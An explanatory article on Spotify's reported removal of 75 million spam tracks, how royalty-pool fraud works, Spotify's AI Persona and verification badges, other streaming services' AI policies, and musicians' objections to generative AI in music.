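# Spotify's removal of 75 million tracks and the debate among artists over AI in music

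## What Spotify removed and how tracks earn money there

Spotify is a music streaming service that reported 761 million users in 184 markets in 2026, including 293 million subscribers. In September 2025, it announced that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks, but it did not say how many were made with AI. On 27 August 2026, the Saudi newspaper Arab News reported in *Saudi artists weigh AI's role in music* that Spotify had removed more than 75 million AI-generated "spam" tracks over the past year. Journalists in many countries have used the figure to show how much AI-made music is being added to streaming services, and Arab News used it to introduce a discussion among Saudi musicians about where AI belongs in their work.

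Spam tracks are ones people upload to exploit a streaming service's payments or search. People were doing this before generative AI, which is software that produces new audio, vocals, melodies or lyrics, usually from a written prompt.

### From the artist to the royalty pool

Most musicians do not deal with Spotify directly. A singer gives a finished song to a distributor, a company such as DistroKid, CD Baby or Believe that delivers recordings from artists and labels to streaming services. The singer also supplies a cover picture and metadata, which is written information about the track such as its title, performer, songwriters and credits. The distributor sends everything to Spotify and usually to its competitors, and the song appears on the profile of whichever artist the metadata names. Spotify pays the label or distributor, which takes a fee or share before paying the singer.

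Spotify relies heavily on people to fill in metadata honestly. It says some uploaders fraudulently deliver music to the profiles of artists who had nothing to do with it, and it has been testing ways for distributors to stop them before the music arrives.

A play on Spotify has no fixed price. The service puts money into a royalty pool and divides the pool among rights holders according to their share of streams:

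payment = pool × (own streams ÷ all streams)

Take an invented month in which the pool holds $1 million and listeners play a billion tracks. Each play is then worth a tenth of a cent, and a band with two million plays earns $2,000 for its label or distributor to pass on. Now suppose someone uses software to add 10 million plays that no human being hears. Subscribers have not paid any more than before, so the pool is still $1 million, but it now has to cover 1.01 billion plays. The owner of the fake plays collects about $9,900, and every dollar of it comes out of what the other rights holders would have received. The band with two million plays loses about $20. Spotify calls this diluting the royalty pool. (How much working musicians really lose this way is a disputed question of its own.)

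Spotify says its total music payouts grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and that "big payouts entice bad actors."

A play counts towards payment on Spotify only if it lasts at least 30 seconds, as MusicRadar explained in *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*. Since 2024, a track must also have at least 1,000 plays before it earns anything. The 1,000-play rule has been controversial from the start, according to Schlinger (2026) in *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen*, published in the German trade magazine MusikWoche. In October 2026, Spotify presented the rule as a defence against spam, saying that tracks that are very probably AI-generated fall short of 1,000 plays ten times as often as other tracks.

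Schlinger gives no rates for the claim. If the comparison is with all other tracks, at most a tenth of those can be falling short, because the share of AI tracks that do so cannot exceed 100 percent. That seems low for a service where almost anyone with a distributor can publish, so Spotify may have been comparing something else. Still, AI tracks plausibly do fall short more often, because a track that nobody seeks out and no bot plays will stay below the threshold and earn nothing.

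### Why anyone uploads thousands of tracks

Until recently, spammers had to put some effort into getting tracks, for example by copying other people's recordings or slicing up an hour of rain. Music generators such as Suno and Google's Lyria removed most of that effort. The user types a description, such as "slow acoustic ballad about leaving home, female voice," and may add lyrics, and the software returns a recording with singing and instruments. Its makers trained it on a large body of music, from which it learned what sounds tend to go together and how they correspond to words like "ballad." Running the same prompt again gives a different song. According to *Spotify去年下架超7500万首AI生成歌曲* (2026), an automatically written brief from the Chinese technology site DoNews, a complete song takes a few seconds to generate.

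A spammer can generate several thousand tracks in the time a band takes to record one, and can have another program type the prompts. The spammer then invents artist names and cover pictures and sends the tracks through one or more distributors. If a distributor charges a flat subscription, additional uploads cost nothing extra. Bots, which are Spotify accounts controlled by software, then play the tracks over and over. People in the industry call this artificial streaming. At the end of the payment period, the distributor pays the spammer as it would any other client.

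Spreading bot plays across thousands of tracks makes the fraud harder to notice. The pool counts only total plays, so one song with 10 million bot plays would earn as much as 5,000 songs with 2,000 each. But a song with 10 million plays in a month is close to a hit, and a hit by a singer with no concerts, press or followers would give somebody at Spotify a reason to investigate. A track with 2,000 plays is less suspicious because a keen amateur might get that many.

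The 1,000-play threshold limits how many tracks a spammer can profitably spread plays across. With 10 million plays, at most 10,000 tracks can reach the threshold. If the same plays were divided evenly among 20,000 tracks, each would have 500 and none would earn anything until it got more. The rule therefore forces the spammer to concentrate plays on fewer tracks, which makes those tracks a little easier to notice but doesn't make the scheme unprofitable.

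The 30-second threshold also explains why some uploaders make tracks that run just over 30 seconds. *Spotify Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks" Details Revealed*, by the music company MN2S, lists such tracks, which exist purely to earn royalties, among the targets of Spotify's new filter. An account that plays 31-second tracks nonstop produces about 2,790 paying plays a day, compared with 480 for three-minute songs. At the faster rate, about 120 accounts could produce the 10 million plays in a month. A bot could skip each three-minute song after 30 seconds, but skipping every song would make the account's listening history stand out.

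Other tactics target real listeners. A spammer can upload duplicates of an existing recording with altered metadata, so that someone looking for the original finds the copy. "SEO" (search engine optimisation) manipulation means choosing titles and artist names to match what people search for. In October 2026 Spotify also mentioned "spammy playlist networks," in a passage that Stereogum quoted in *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026). A playlist with an attractive name can mix dozens of filler tracks with a few songs the listener knows.

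None of this requires AI. A spammer can upload the same recording of rain under a thousand titles. A fully AI-generated track also isn't necessarily spam. For example, someone might use Suno to make a song about her sister's wedding and put it on Spotify for the guests. In July 2026, Sam Duboff, who heads marketing and policy for Spotify's music business, said that AI had brought no entirely new spam tactics but had taken the old ones to another level, according to TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers*.

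### The history of the 75 million

On 25 September 2025, Spotify said it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months, "a period marked by the explosion of generative AI tools." The figure appeared in a post announcing new policies on impersonation, spam and the disclosure of AI use. Spotify gave it in the introduction, while explaining that it had fought spam for a decade.

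Spotify did not say that AI caused the removals, though a reader could easily infer it because that sentence mentions them together. Elsewhere in the post, the company listed the tactics involved as mass uploads, duplicates, search manipulation and artificially short tracks, and said AI tools had made them easier to exploit. It described the music that fraudsters deliver to other people's profiles as "AI-generated or otherwise." The 75 million tracks therefore probably included a great deal of AI music, but Spotify did not say what share.

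News coverage changed Spotify's wording almost at once. The trade publication Music Business Worldwide stayed close to the original in its headline, *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. But in the first sentence of *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown*, the British music magazine The Quietus wrote that Spotify "says it has removed 75 million AI-generated tracks." MusicRadar reported that Spotify had admitted to removing 75 million AI tracks. Digital Watch, in *Spotify removes 75 million tracks in AI crackdown*, wrote of "AI-generated spam, deepfakes, and fake artist uploads." The wording probably changed because Spotify's post was about AI, Spotify promised "AI protections" in the title, and the number was the most striking detail.

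In July 2026 the figure returned to the news with Duboff's remarks, and this time the reported dates changed too. TechSpot reported that Spotify had removed 75 million AI-generated tracks "in 2025 alone." DoNews reported that Spotify announced on 16 July that it had taken down more than 75 million AI-generated songs "last year." The Irish site TechCentral.ie wrote in *Spotify removes 75m AI 'slop' tracks from its platform* (2026) that the company "has now removed" that many "spam-like tracks," but gave no period. ("Slop" is a disparaging word for low-effort, mass-produced AI content.) Calendar 2025 and the 12 months before 25 September 2025 overlap by less than nine months. Spotify may have counted both periods and got more than 75 million each time, but it seems much more likely that a journalist changed "12 months" from an old post to "2025."

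The July reports also disagree about what the tracks were. TechSpot described all 75 million as low-effort content with little human creativity beyond a lazy prompt. The Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, in *75 millió úgynevezett zenét törölt a Spotify az AI-szemét elleni harcban*, wrote that not every deleted recording was made entirely by AI. The PCWPlus account is more reliable because it fits the tactics listed in Spotify's original post, which can involve music made without AI, such as old recordings that spammers duplicate and upload.

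*Namibia: Spotify Removes 75m Ai Songs* (2026), which allAfrica republished from The Namibian, has a headline that doesn't match its article. The article explains that Spotify was targeting mass-produced songs uploaded to manipulate royalties, not musicians who use AI as a creative tool. In August the music-business site Hypebot ran the headline *Good News! Spotify Removed 75 Million AI-Generated Slop Music Tracks* (2026) above a line about Spotify's "new filter," but the filter came after the removals. In September 2025, when the 75 million tracks were already gone, Spotify was still planning to introduce the filter that autumn. It described the filter as a system that would tag spammers and stop recommending their tracks.

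Arab News made a similar distinction in its August report. It called the tracks AI-generated, then said, crediting the Los Angeles Times and Rolling Stone, that Spotify was acting against mass-produced content that manipulates the platform through fake streams, misleading metadata and automated uploads. The report's claim that the removals took place in the "past year" is harder to defend, because the only 12 months for which Spotify has publicly given the 75 million figure ended eleven months before the article came out.

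On 20 October 2026 Spotify published *Prioritizing Human Artistry*, a one-year update on its policies. The update again gave the figure of 75 million removed tracks, but Spotify did not say whether these were new removals. EconoTimes, in *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), compared the update with the earlier statement and noted that Spotify had specified no period for the latest total. Some other reporters gave a period. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, placed the removals "earlier this year" in one sentence and "in the last year" in another. Both dates are wrong if Spotify was repeating its old figure.

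The simplest explanation for Spotify's October 2026 figure of "over 75 million" removed tracks is that it repeats the 2025 figure. A running total from September 2024 would have reached around 150 million if removals had continued at anything like the first year's pace, and Spotify would have had every reason to say so. If the company instead counted a fresh 12 months, the new count happened to pass the same round number, though "over 75 million" is also true of any larger number. A change in the description counts against repetition. Spotify called the tracks "spammy" in 2025, whereas *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) quotes the company as saying they had committed "serious or repeated violations of our rules." That might be a wider category with its own count, or only a more formal phrase for the same tracks. Until Spotify says what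 period the October figure covers, nobody can use it as evidence that removals rose, fell or continued at the same rate.

### What a count of removals leaves open

The 75 million figure is less informative than it seems, even with the correct date. Its most obvious omission, though not its only one, is the share of removed tracks made with AI.

In its post, Spotify does not say how long the tracks had been on the service, how many plays they had, or how much they earned before it caught them. It also does not say whether the count includes uploads it blocked before publication. Those uploads would not have taken money from the royalty pool or competed with other tracks for listeners, whereas a track that stayed up for six months may have done both.

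The total of 75 million is odd when compared with the number of tracks uploaded to Spotify. Reports from July 2026 put uploads at about 100,000 a day. TechSpot attributed all of these to bots, while DoNews gave the number as the platform's whole daily intake, which is the more natural reading, since human musicians release songs every day too. At that rate, Spotify would receive 36.5 million tracks a year, just under half of the 75 million removed.

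At that rate, the removals cannot consist only of that year's new releases. Spotify may have cleared out many older tracks too, or the figure of 100,000 a day may count only tracks that get through and leave out blocked uploads. Spotify may also have received more tracks in 2024 and 2025 than that later figure suggests, although one would expect fewer, since AI generators were still spreading. All three explanations can be partly true. The difference matters because a purge of old tracks happens once, whereas ongoing removals of 75 million a year, or about 205,000 a day, would mean that Spotify was turning away or deleting about twice as many tracks as it reportedly took in.

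The 75 million tracks may also represent far fewer pieces of music, possibly from a small number of uploaders. Spotify lists duplicates as one of the tactics, and a spammer who uploads one recording under 500 titles adds 500 to the count.

Spotify also did not report in its post how many of the 75 million tracks it removed by mistake. Its systems must have deleted some legitimate tracks, and the company showed it was aware of this risk when it promised to roll out its new filter "conservatively" to avoid penalising the wrong uploaders.

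Many reports compared the removals with the size of Spotify's catalogue, which MusicRadar put at around 100 million tracks. Digital Watch called the purge "almost half of its total archive." That is roughly the share one gets by adding the 75 million removed tracks to the 100 million that remained, since 75 out of 175 is 43 percent. But this calculation only makes sense if all 75 million tracks were on Spotify at the same time, and Spotify reported removing them over 12 months.

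Spotify removed the 75 million tracks over a year, so comparing that total with the number of tracks available at one time does not show how much of the catalog was spam. That share depends on how long each spam track stayed up. If Spotify published all 75 million and deleted each after a week, then at 205,000 a day about 1.4 million would have been on the service at any moment, or 1.4 percent of what a listener could find there. With an average stay of a month, it would have been 6.2 million, or about 6 percent. For spam to approach half of the catalog, the typical spam track would have had to stay up for more than a year, and some may have. The September post does not give the average stay, which is needed to calculate the actual share.

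The 100 million figure is also imprecise. In 2026 Spotify still described its catalogue as "over 100 million tracks," about the same figure MusicRadar had used for the year before. A service that takes in tens of millions of tracks a year and keeps most of them should soon have well over 100 million. The figure is a convenient minimum for the company to quote, and percentages calculated from it will tend to be too high.

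### The 50 million

The October 2026 statement did give a new figure of more than 50 million spam and "slop" tracks that Spotify had taken out of its recommendations, the songs it suggests through personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly and Release Radar. EconoTimes, Schlinger and Houghton all give the period as 2026 so far. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, writes "over the last year," which is probably a looser description of the same period.

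Taking a track out of recommendations is much milder than deleting it. The track can stay on the service, where people can search for it, play it and add it to their own playlists, and legitimate plays still earn royalties. But it loses the listeners Spotify would otherwise have sent. This may matter little to a spammer who relies on bots, since bots can play a track without it being recommended. A spammer who relies on half-attentive people not noticing filler in an endless playlist could lose most of their income.

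Spotify said that it arrived at these tracks by studying what listeners skipped, ignored or told it they didn't want to hear. Paul quotes the company as saying that "a clear pattern emerged", in which the unpopular tracks were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam. It identified them by combining listener behaviour with upload patterns, metadata and several outside AI detection tools, whose limits it acknowledged. This pattern is somewhat circular as evidence about AI music, because if skipping helps to decide which tracks Spotify classes as slop, listeners can be expected to skip slop. The method may still work well for keeping tedious music out of people's playlists. But the 50 million is a count of tracks that Spotify judged likely to be slop or spam and, like the 75 million, it includes an unknown amount of AI music.

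Some reporters soon conflated the two figures. Spotify had stopped recommending 50 million tracks, some of them perhaps AI songs, and may have left most of them on the service. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, wrote that the company had not necessarily removed the 50 million, and Houghton wrote that it had not deleted them all. But eight days after the announcement, River (2026) had the headline *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks* in New Noise Magazine, which would lead anyone who saw only the headline to think that Spotify had deleted 50 million AI songs.

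Adding the numbers to reach 125 million would also be a mistake. If the October total of removals covers 2026, the sum may count some tracks twice, since Spotify could have dropped a track from recommendations in March 2026 and deleted it in June for breaking the rules. If the total dates from 2025, the sum combines different years and different penalties.

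## Spotify's rule of allowing AI tools and acting on spam and false identity

Spotify lets people release music made with AI and pays them when listeners play it. It acts against spam and against uploaders who misrepresent whose voice is on a track or who the artist is. Charlie Hellman, who runs Spotify's music product, and Sam Duboff defended this approach at a press briefing in September 2025, on the day the company announced that it had removed 75 million tracks.

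Hellman said that every new music technology has had musicians who embraced it and musicians who didn't, but "it was the artists that got to decide," Music Business Worldwide reported. In its post that day, Spotify gave multitrack tape, synthesizers and the pitch-correction software Auto-Tune as examples. A record shop that refused to stock synthesizer music in 1980 would have been taking sides in an argument among musicians, and would have missed much of the decade's music. A streaming service has more reason to stay out of such arguments, because a singer it turns away loses far more listeners than she would have lost from one shop's refusal.

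Duboff added that a song doesn't have to be "categorically AI or not AI at all." One songwriter might write and sing a song and have a generator supply the strings, while another might generate a whole song and then replace the vocal with her own. Anyone who wants to ban AI music has to find out what each of them did and decide which to ban. Deception is easier to define, because it depends on whether a singer agreed to the use of her voice, and nobody needs to analyse the audio to find that out. It is also easier to say who deception hurts, whereas a person who generates a song, says so and finds forty listeners has fooled nobody.

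Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group, two of the largest record companies, welcomed the policies. Universal also asked streaming services to do more, including checking where recordings come from and how artists' names and likenesses are used.

The comparison with synthesizers works well for AI-assisted tracks but less well for fully AI-generated ones, because somebody still had to play the synthesizer. When a generator supplies the entire recording, the "artist" who gets to decide may be a person who has never made music before, and the decision affects other musicians because they are paid from the same royalty pool. Spotify's practice has also moved away from its principle. In the 2025 post it said that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it." By October 2026 it was using outside AI detection tools, among other signals, to decide what not to recommend.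 If those tools carry any weight, then of two equally dull tracks with the same skip rate, the one that looks AI-generated is more likely to disappear from recommendations. Spotify could reasonably reply that it treats AI only as a clue to mass production, but that still isn't quite equal treatment.

### Spam, cloned voices and other people's profiles

Spotify can stop recommending a spammer's tracks or delete them, and it makes no difference whether the spammer used a generator or a microphone.

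Spotify has a stricter rule for voice clones, which are AI imitations of a particular person's voice. On a help page for musicians, *Music that impersonates another artist's voice*, it promises to remove songs that replicate an artist's voice without permission, with exceptions such as some parody. The rule still applies if the uploader calls the song an "AI version" of the singer, or if the credits leave out the singer's name but the voice is clearly recognisable.

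But Spotify acts on voice clones only after the artist or a representative files a claim. It says it can't know whether a familiar voice is a cleared sample or a collaboration, which is true, since the same recording can be legitimate or not depending on a contract Spotify has never seen. Artists therefore have to find the clones themselves. Sony Music said in spring 2026 that it had sought the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs imitating its artists across streaming services, according to The Star's *Spotify rolls out badge to distinguish human artists from AI* (2026). Sony can pay people to look for these songs, while an independent singer has to hope that a fan tells her about them.

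Spotify's Artist Profile Protection is meant to counter tracks that fraudsters deliver to another artist's profile. Spotify released the feature in limited beta in March 2026, and McNeal reported in October that the company planned to offer it to all artists by the end of the year.

Once a member of the artist's team turns the feature on, Spotify notifies the team whenever a distributor delivers a release with the artist's name on it. The team can take the name off an incorrect release before it comes out or up to 28 days afterwards. If nobody responds, the release goes live under the artist's name.

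Spotify is testing a stricter setting for artists who often receive false deliveries, under which a release doesn't carry the artist's name until the artist's team approves it. The risk is that a manager forgets to approve a real album and it comes out late. To prevent that, Spotify gives the artist a code, called a key, that trusted distributors can attach to releases to bypass approval. If the key leaks, Spotify can replace it.

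When an artist's team declines a release, Spotify keeps it off the profile and out of the artist's statistics and listener recommendations. The recording may still be on the service, and an artist who wants it removed has to report it separately. The ordinary setting also works only if somebody checks for deliveries. A singer who has retired or died may have nobody doing this, which makes the profile a good target. ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) mentions criticism that Spotify was too slow to act against AI fakes of deceased artists. Profile protection will help in such cases only if an estate or label uses it.

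### The AI Persona badge

In the summer of 2025 the Velvet Sundown, a band that did not exist, collected millions of streams in a few weeks, partly because Spotify's Discover Weekly playlists recommended it. Its creators had made the project with generative AI and circulated AI-generated photographs of the supposed members. Spotify had no label for such cases, while YouTube, Meta and TikTok were taking steps to label AI-generated content (Michigan Public, 2025).

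That September, Duboff said the story would have been "really different" if AI Credits, which display what artists disclose about their use of AI, had existed earlier. This assumes that the creators would have filled them in, which seems unlikely for people who invented band photographs.

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" label, which it can apply without the uploader's cooperation. The label is for artists whose public identity represents "an AI-generated photorealistic human." Artists can switch it on in Spotify for Artists, the company's site for managing profiles. Spotify also reviews the names and images on profiles, and when it identifies an AI persona, it labels the profile "Likely AI Persona." It then notifies the artist, who can appeal or confirm the label, which changes to "AI Persona" once confirmed. If the artist does neither, the "Likely AI Persona" label stays.

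The badges began to appear in mid-September on profiles, in search results and beside tracks in playlists, and by October thousands of profiles had one, as Stereogum reported. Spotify also leaves AI Personas out of its editorial playlists and personalised recommendations by default. It can still recommend a persona's music to listeners who follow it or otherwise show a deliberate interest.

Spotify began by reviewing only artists above certain audience thresholds, which it didn't specify. It said this made careful review manageable and would still cover the vast majority of profiles that people visit. This is a sensible way to protect listeners, but it does much less against royalty fraud, because a spammer who spreads bot plays over thousands of invented singers keeps each one too small for review.

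The threshold also gives small uploaders a reason to keep quiet. Anyone who admits to running an AI Persona loses recommendations and can't remove the badge without contacting Spotify. Someone with a similar profile and a small audience can say nothing and keep any recommendations the music would otherwise get. Even above the threshold, the only benefit of disclosing is that the badge reads "AI Persona" instead of "Likely AI Persona." Spotify said it hoped for as much openness as it had seen with AI Credits, but it had promised not to down-rank tracks for disclosing how they were made. Fewer people will probably disclose an AI Persona, because doing so loses them recommendations.

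Spotify stresses that the badge is "not about how the music was made." Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, noted that much of the music on such profiles is probably also AI-generated. But a shy composer who records every instrument herself could get the badge and lose her recommendations if she presents the songs as the work of an invented woman with an AI-generated face. Conversely, the Velvet Sundown's creators could have released exactly the same songs without falling under the definition if they had used a painting of a sunset instead of band photographs.

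Spotify allows people to release fully AI-generated tracks under their real names. For example, a dentist might make songs by typing prompts into Suno and release them with her own name and photograph, without cloning anyone's voice or inventing a singer. Spotify accepts the songs, pays for legitimate plays once a song passes 1,000 of them, and may recommend them. Listeners will see no sign of AI unless she discloses it. If she uploads fifty songs a day, she may trip the spam filter, and if listeners keep skipping her music, Spotify may class it as "slop" and stop recommending it. Otherwise, the policies of 2025 and 2026 do not restrict her. Many opponents of AI music would call this a loophole. For Hellman, this is how the rule should work, since the dentist is an artist who has decided which tools to use.

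### Verified by Spotify

In April 2026, a few months before announcing the AI Persona badge, Spotify introduced Verified by Spotify, a badge for human artists. To qualify, an artist normally needs at least 10,000 monthly active listeners over three consecutive months and at least 1,000 followers. Spotify may relax these requirements for artists who are important to music history or are building momentum. It also checks that the artist has not repeatedly broken its rules, that the biography isn't deceptive, and that the profile has some public evidence of a career, such as concert dates, merchandise or linked social media accounts.

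Artists who use AI tools "responsibly" can qualify if they present themselves authentically, but profiles that appear primarily to represent "AI-generated or AI-persona artists" can't. The dentist is a real and accountable person, but a generator made everything in her catalogue, so a reviewer could defend either accepting or rejecting her. That ambiguity is a little awkward for Spotify, which objects to sorting music into AI and not AI.

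Spotify had verified 300,000 artists by October, according to Paul. In August it had said that the verified artists, most of them independent, made up more than 99 percent of the artists listeners actively search for. Verification therefore covers most artists people already know, but a teenage musician with 400 monthly listeners doesn't qualify. She doesn't get an AI Persona badge either, so her profile can look the same as that of an AI singer too small for Spotify to review. If listeners start to treat a missing badge as a warning, beginners will suffer most.

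Spotify has added a section on career highlights, release patterns and live performances to every artist's page, verified or not. The Star reported that the company compared it to nutritional labelling. It will be most useful for artists who have already played concerts.

### How other services treat AI music

Deezer, a French competitor, uses its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. The Next Web (2026) reports that Deezer excludes them from recommendations and editorial playlists. It doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent, which in 2025 were up to 70 percent of the plays these tracks received. Listeners can also hide AI songs, according to Houghton.

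Tidal has gone further than Spotify on royalties. Since 15 July 2026, it has labelled recordings it identifies as wholly AI-generated and paid nothing on them. Tidal "will accept AI-generated music," as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*, but it removes music that impersonates artists or is linked to fraud. Uploaders of wholly AI-generated music also can't use Tidal's direct-to-fan sales, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*.

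Tidal's policy partly answers Duboff's point about the false binary, because it shows that a service can accept that AI use is a spectrum and still act against wholly AI-generated recordings. But someone who adds a real tambourine to a generated song can argue that the recording is no longer wholly AI-generated. Tidal plans to extend its measures to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection improves, which will again raise the question of where to draw the line. Tidal will take no action over AI-generated compositions, so a human band that performs a song written by software will still get paid.

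Mistakes are also more serious under Tidal's rule. If Tidal wrongly identifies a folk singer's recording as AI, she loses her royalties until she persuades its support staff, who may look at evidence of how she made it. If Spotify mistakes the same recording for slop, she still gets paid for her plays but loses recommendations, which may hurt just as much over time.

Apple Music relies on labels and distributors to disclose the use of AI. It introduced "Transparency Tags" in March 2026, and according to AI Musicpreneur, labels and distributors must apply them when AI generates a "material portion" of the artwork, recording, composition or video. Apple lets them decide what counts as material. A label that lies may go undetected, though Apple can remove music that doesn't comply. In August, the British distributor Absolute Label Services wrote in *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI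 Transparency* that Apple was introducing labels for music in which AI had played a material role. In October, McNeal mentioned that YouTube Music had recently introduced AI labels too.

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has the strictest rule. It bans music "produced entirely or mainly by AI" and reserves the right to remove tracks on suspicion, according to AI Musicpreneur's *What’s allowed on Spotify can get you banned on Bandcamp*. Bandcamp also encourages users to report music they suspect. A human producer whose work sounds synthetic therefore faces a greater risk from a mistaken report there than on Spotify.

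The table shows how each service treats a fully AI-generated track.

| Service | Allowed | Labelled | Recommended | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Yes, unless it is spam or an unauthorised voice clone | Only if the artist discloses it; separate badge for AI Personas | Yes, unless it comes from an AI Persona or Spotify classes it as slop or spam | Yes, for legitimate plays above the threshold |
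| Deezer | Yes | Yes, using Deezer's own detection | No | Not for fraudulent plays |
| Tidal | Yes, unless it impersonates an artist or involves fraud | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Apple Music | Yes | Yes, if the label or distributor declares it | Unclear | Unclear |
| YouTube Music | Yes | Yes, though how consistently is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bandcamp | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

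### Objections to Spotify's approach

Holt accused Spotify of avoiding its problem by hiding tracks without necessarily deleting them. One reason to keep the tracks is that Spotify isn't always sure they are slop or spam, and it can reverse a mistake more easily if the track is still there. Another is that slop, unlike fraud, doesn't break any rule. Humans also record music that listeners skip, and people don't generally expect Spotify to delete it. ROMBO Magazine says that Spotify reported a marked decrease in complaints after six months of adjustments to its recommendations. If so, hiding tracks may have achieved most of what listeners wanted, though it is hard to say how much without figures.

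Deleting a track affects royalties more than hiding it does, since a hidden track can still earn them. Houghton describes Spotify's policy as "anti-fraud rather than anti-AI," and Spotify's defence is that royalties follow listener engagement. A subscriber who searches for an AI song and plays it every morning does not seem to be cheating anyone. But a musician who thinks no fully AI-generated track should share the royalty pool would object even to sincere listening like hers. Better fraud detection won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the pool is for.

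According to one rumour, Spotify was adding AI tracks to its editorial playlists to reduce its royalty payments. Duboff called such rumours "categorically and absolutely false" and said that Spotify neither generates nor owns any music. Not owning music doesn't fully rule out the rumour, because a service could in principle save money by favouring music that it licenses cheaply from others. The AI Persona policy is better evidence for Duboff's denial, since a company that wanted to fill its playlists with artificial singers probably wouldn't exclude them by default.

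The complaint about labels is harder for Spotify to answer. When 404 Media covered Tidal's new policy in the summer of 2026, it reported that Spotify still had "plenty of unlabeled AI-generated tracks". The AI Persona badge has since reduced the number of artificial singers who pass as human, but it doesn't apply to songs. AI Credits apply to songs but are voluntary, and Spotify itself warns that a missing credit doesn't mean a song was made without AI. Its main argument against a general label is that AI use comes in degrees. That is a good reason not to put the same label on a generated song and a human song with AI mixing, but it doesn't explain why Spotify couldn't label the clear cases, as Tidal does. The better argument is that detection is sometimes wrong, and a false "AI" label could damage a musician's reputation.

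Spotify also builds its own AI products. In 2023 it launched an AI DJ, which chooses songs and talks between them, and it has a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs for AI-narrated audiobooks. ROMBO Magazine calls the removal of junk from recommendations "a product decision" and says it is narrower than a moral position on AI. Spotify would probably agree. It has never said that AI is bad for music, so it can offer an AI DJ and delete spam without contradicting itself.

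In February 2026 Spotify launched a beta version of About the Song, which shows short AI-generated summaries drawn from articles on other websites. The summary for the singer Lorde's song "Current Affairs" described her performing it on tour, stripping down to her underwear while a dancer poured water over her stomach. On 16 July she wrote on Instagram that this was "not the song i did that in." TechRadar's *Pop singer Lorde slammed Spotify’s AI ‘About the Song’ feature* (2026) reported that she also objected to the whole idea, saying that an AI-generated meaning beside a song "feels like it limits free interpretation." She asked Spotify to let artists opt out.

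The feature's mistake was about a stage show, although Arab News later described it as an inaccurate interpretation of one of her songs. Her point about interpretation would stand even if every fact had been right. It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the mistake. MusicRadar's *Hey Spotify, I’m going to go out on a limb* reports that Spotify attributed the passage to a review of a Brisbane concert on the Australian site The Music, so the reviewer may have mixed up the songs.

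Spotify removed the passage but left up information about the song from other sources. It told TechRadar that "when something's off, we move fast to fix it." In another statement, it said that the feature presents cited information from third parties and that the company was using feedback from artists and fans to improve it. Neither statement addressed her request to opt out. According to Spotify's help page *About the Song*, the company adds summaries automatically once a song has enough streams and enough reliable coverage online. Artists can respond with a thumbs up or thumbs down and a short form.

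In September 2025 Hellman had said that artists got to decide how to respond to each new technology. Lorde had made a decision about AI and her own song, but the most Spotify offered her was a correction. Spotify shows its summary on the same screen people see while the song is playing, which is like a newspaper printing its review on the record sleeve. That makes it harder to defend the summary as a kind of review rather than part of the recording, though the company could argue this, since musicians can't opt out of reviews.

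## The view that generative AI should stay out of music

Lurelin, the frontman of the Saudi death metal band Ataraxiom, goes further than Lorde, who was objecting to one Spotify feature. "I am completely anti-generative AI in all art forms, not just music," he told Arab News in August 2026. He argued that a machine has no life to draw on, and that much of what makes music worthwhile comes from people working on it together. Other musicians say that people who rely on generators won't learn to play or write music.

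### Who refuses

The American R&B singer SZA told the magazine i-D in March 2026 that "I feel like I'm at war because of AI," according to Lakes Media Network's *SZA says her 'why' for third album is preserving humanity*. In June she wrote on Instagram that musicians who support AI music are "DISGUSTING" and that nothing they could say to her would make it okay. She also alleged that the producer Diplo owns a stake in Suno and is trying to train it on the work of Black writers and producers, TheWrap reported. Diplo's representative did not immediately respond. SZA seems to reject AI music outright, not just the way it is trained, since she made no exception for musicians who support licensed generators.

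In an Instagram post in May, Jack Antonoff, who fronts the band Bleachers and has produced Taylor Swift and Lorde, described making music as an "ancient ritual" and said that without the process the work is "nothingness." TheWrap quoted the post in *Jack Antonoff Blasts 'Godless Whores' Who Create Art With AI* (2026). Ash Avildsen, who founded the label Sumerian Records, plans to open an anti-AI music and video platform called Bands.com on 16 March 2027, according to Seneca's *Ash Avildsen Announces Bands.com Anti-AI Music & Video Platform* (2026).

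Many well-known critics of AI don't argue that it should stay out of music entirely. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* names Lorde and SZA among the most outspoken critics of AI, but the complaint it cites is about song summaries. It also mentions a 2024 open letter in which Billie Eilish, Stevie Wonder and hundreds of others warned against AI uses that could infringe and devalue human artists' work. Somebody could sign that letter and still use a generator whose developer pays the people whose work it was trained on. The Tasty Biscuits, an R&B band in Dubai, told Khaleej Times that AI music became "deeply unsettling" once they learned how companies train the models. They reject albums made entirely from prompts but are happy for AI to assist musicians.

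### Whether a song needs a life behind it

Lurelin asked, "How can you sing the blues if you can't cry?" He also asked how anyone could tell a story without having lived. He seems to assume that a song expresses a feeling only if its maker has had feelings of that kind. On this view, an AI-generated blues song sounds sad but doesn't express anyone's sadness, because the generator has never felt any.

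Leo Tolstoy defended a similar premise in *What Is Art?* (1897). He argued that art happens when one person deliberately passes on to others a feeling he has lived through. His example is a boy who meets a wolf and tells the story so well that his listeners feel the fear he felt.

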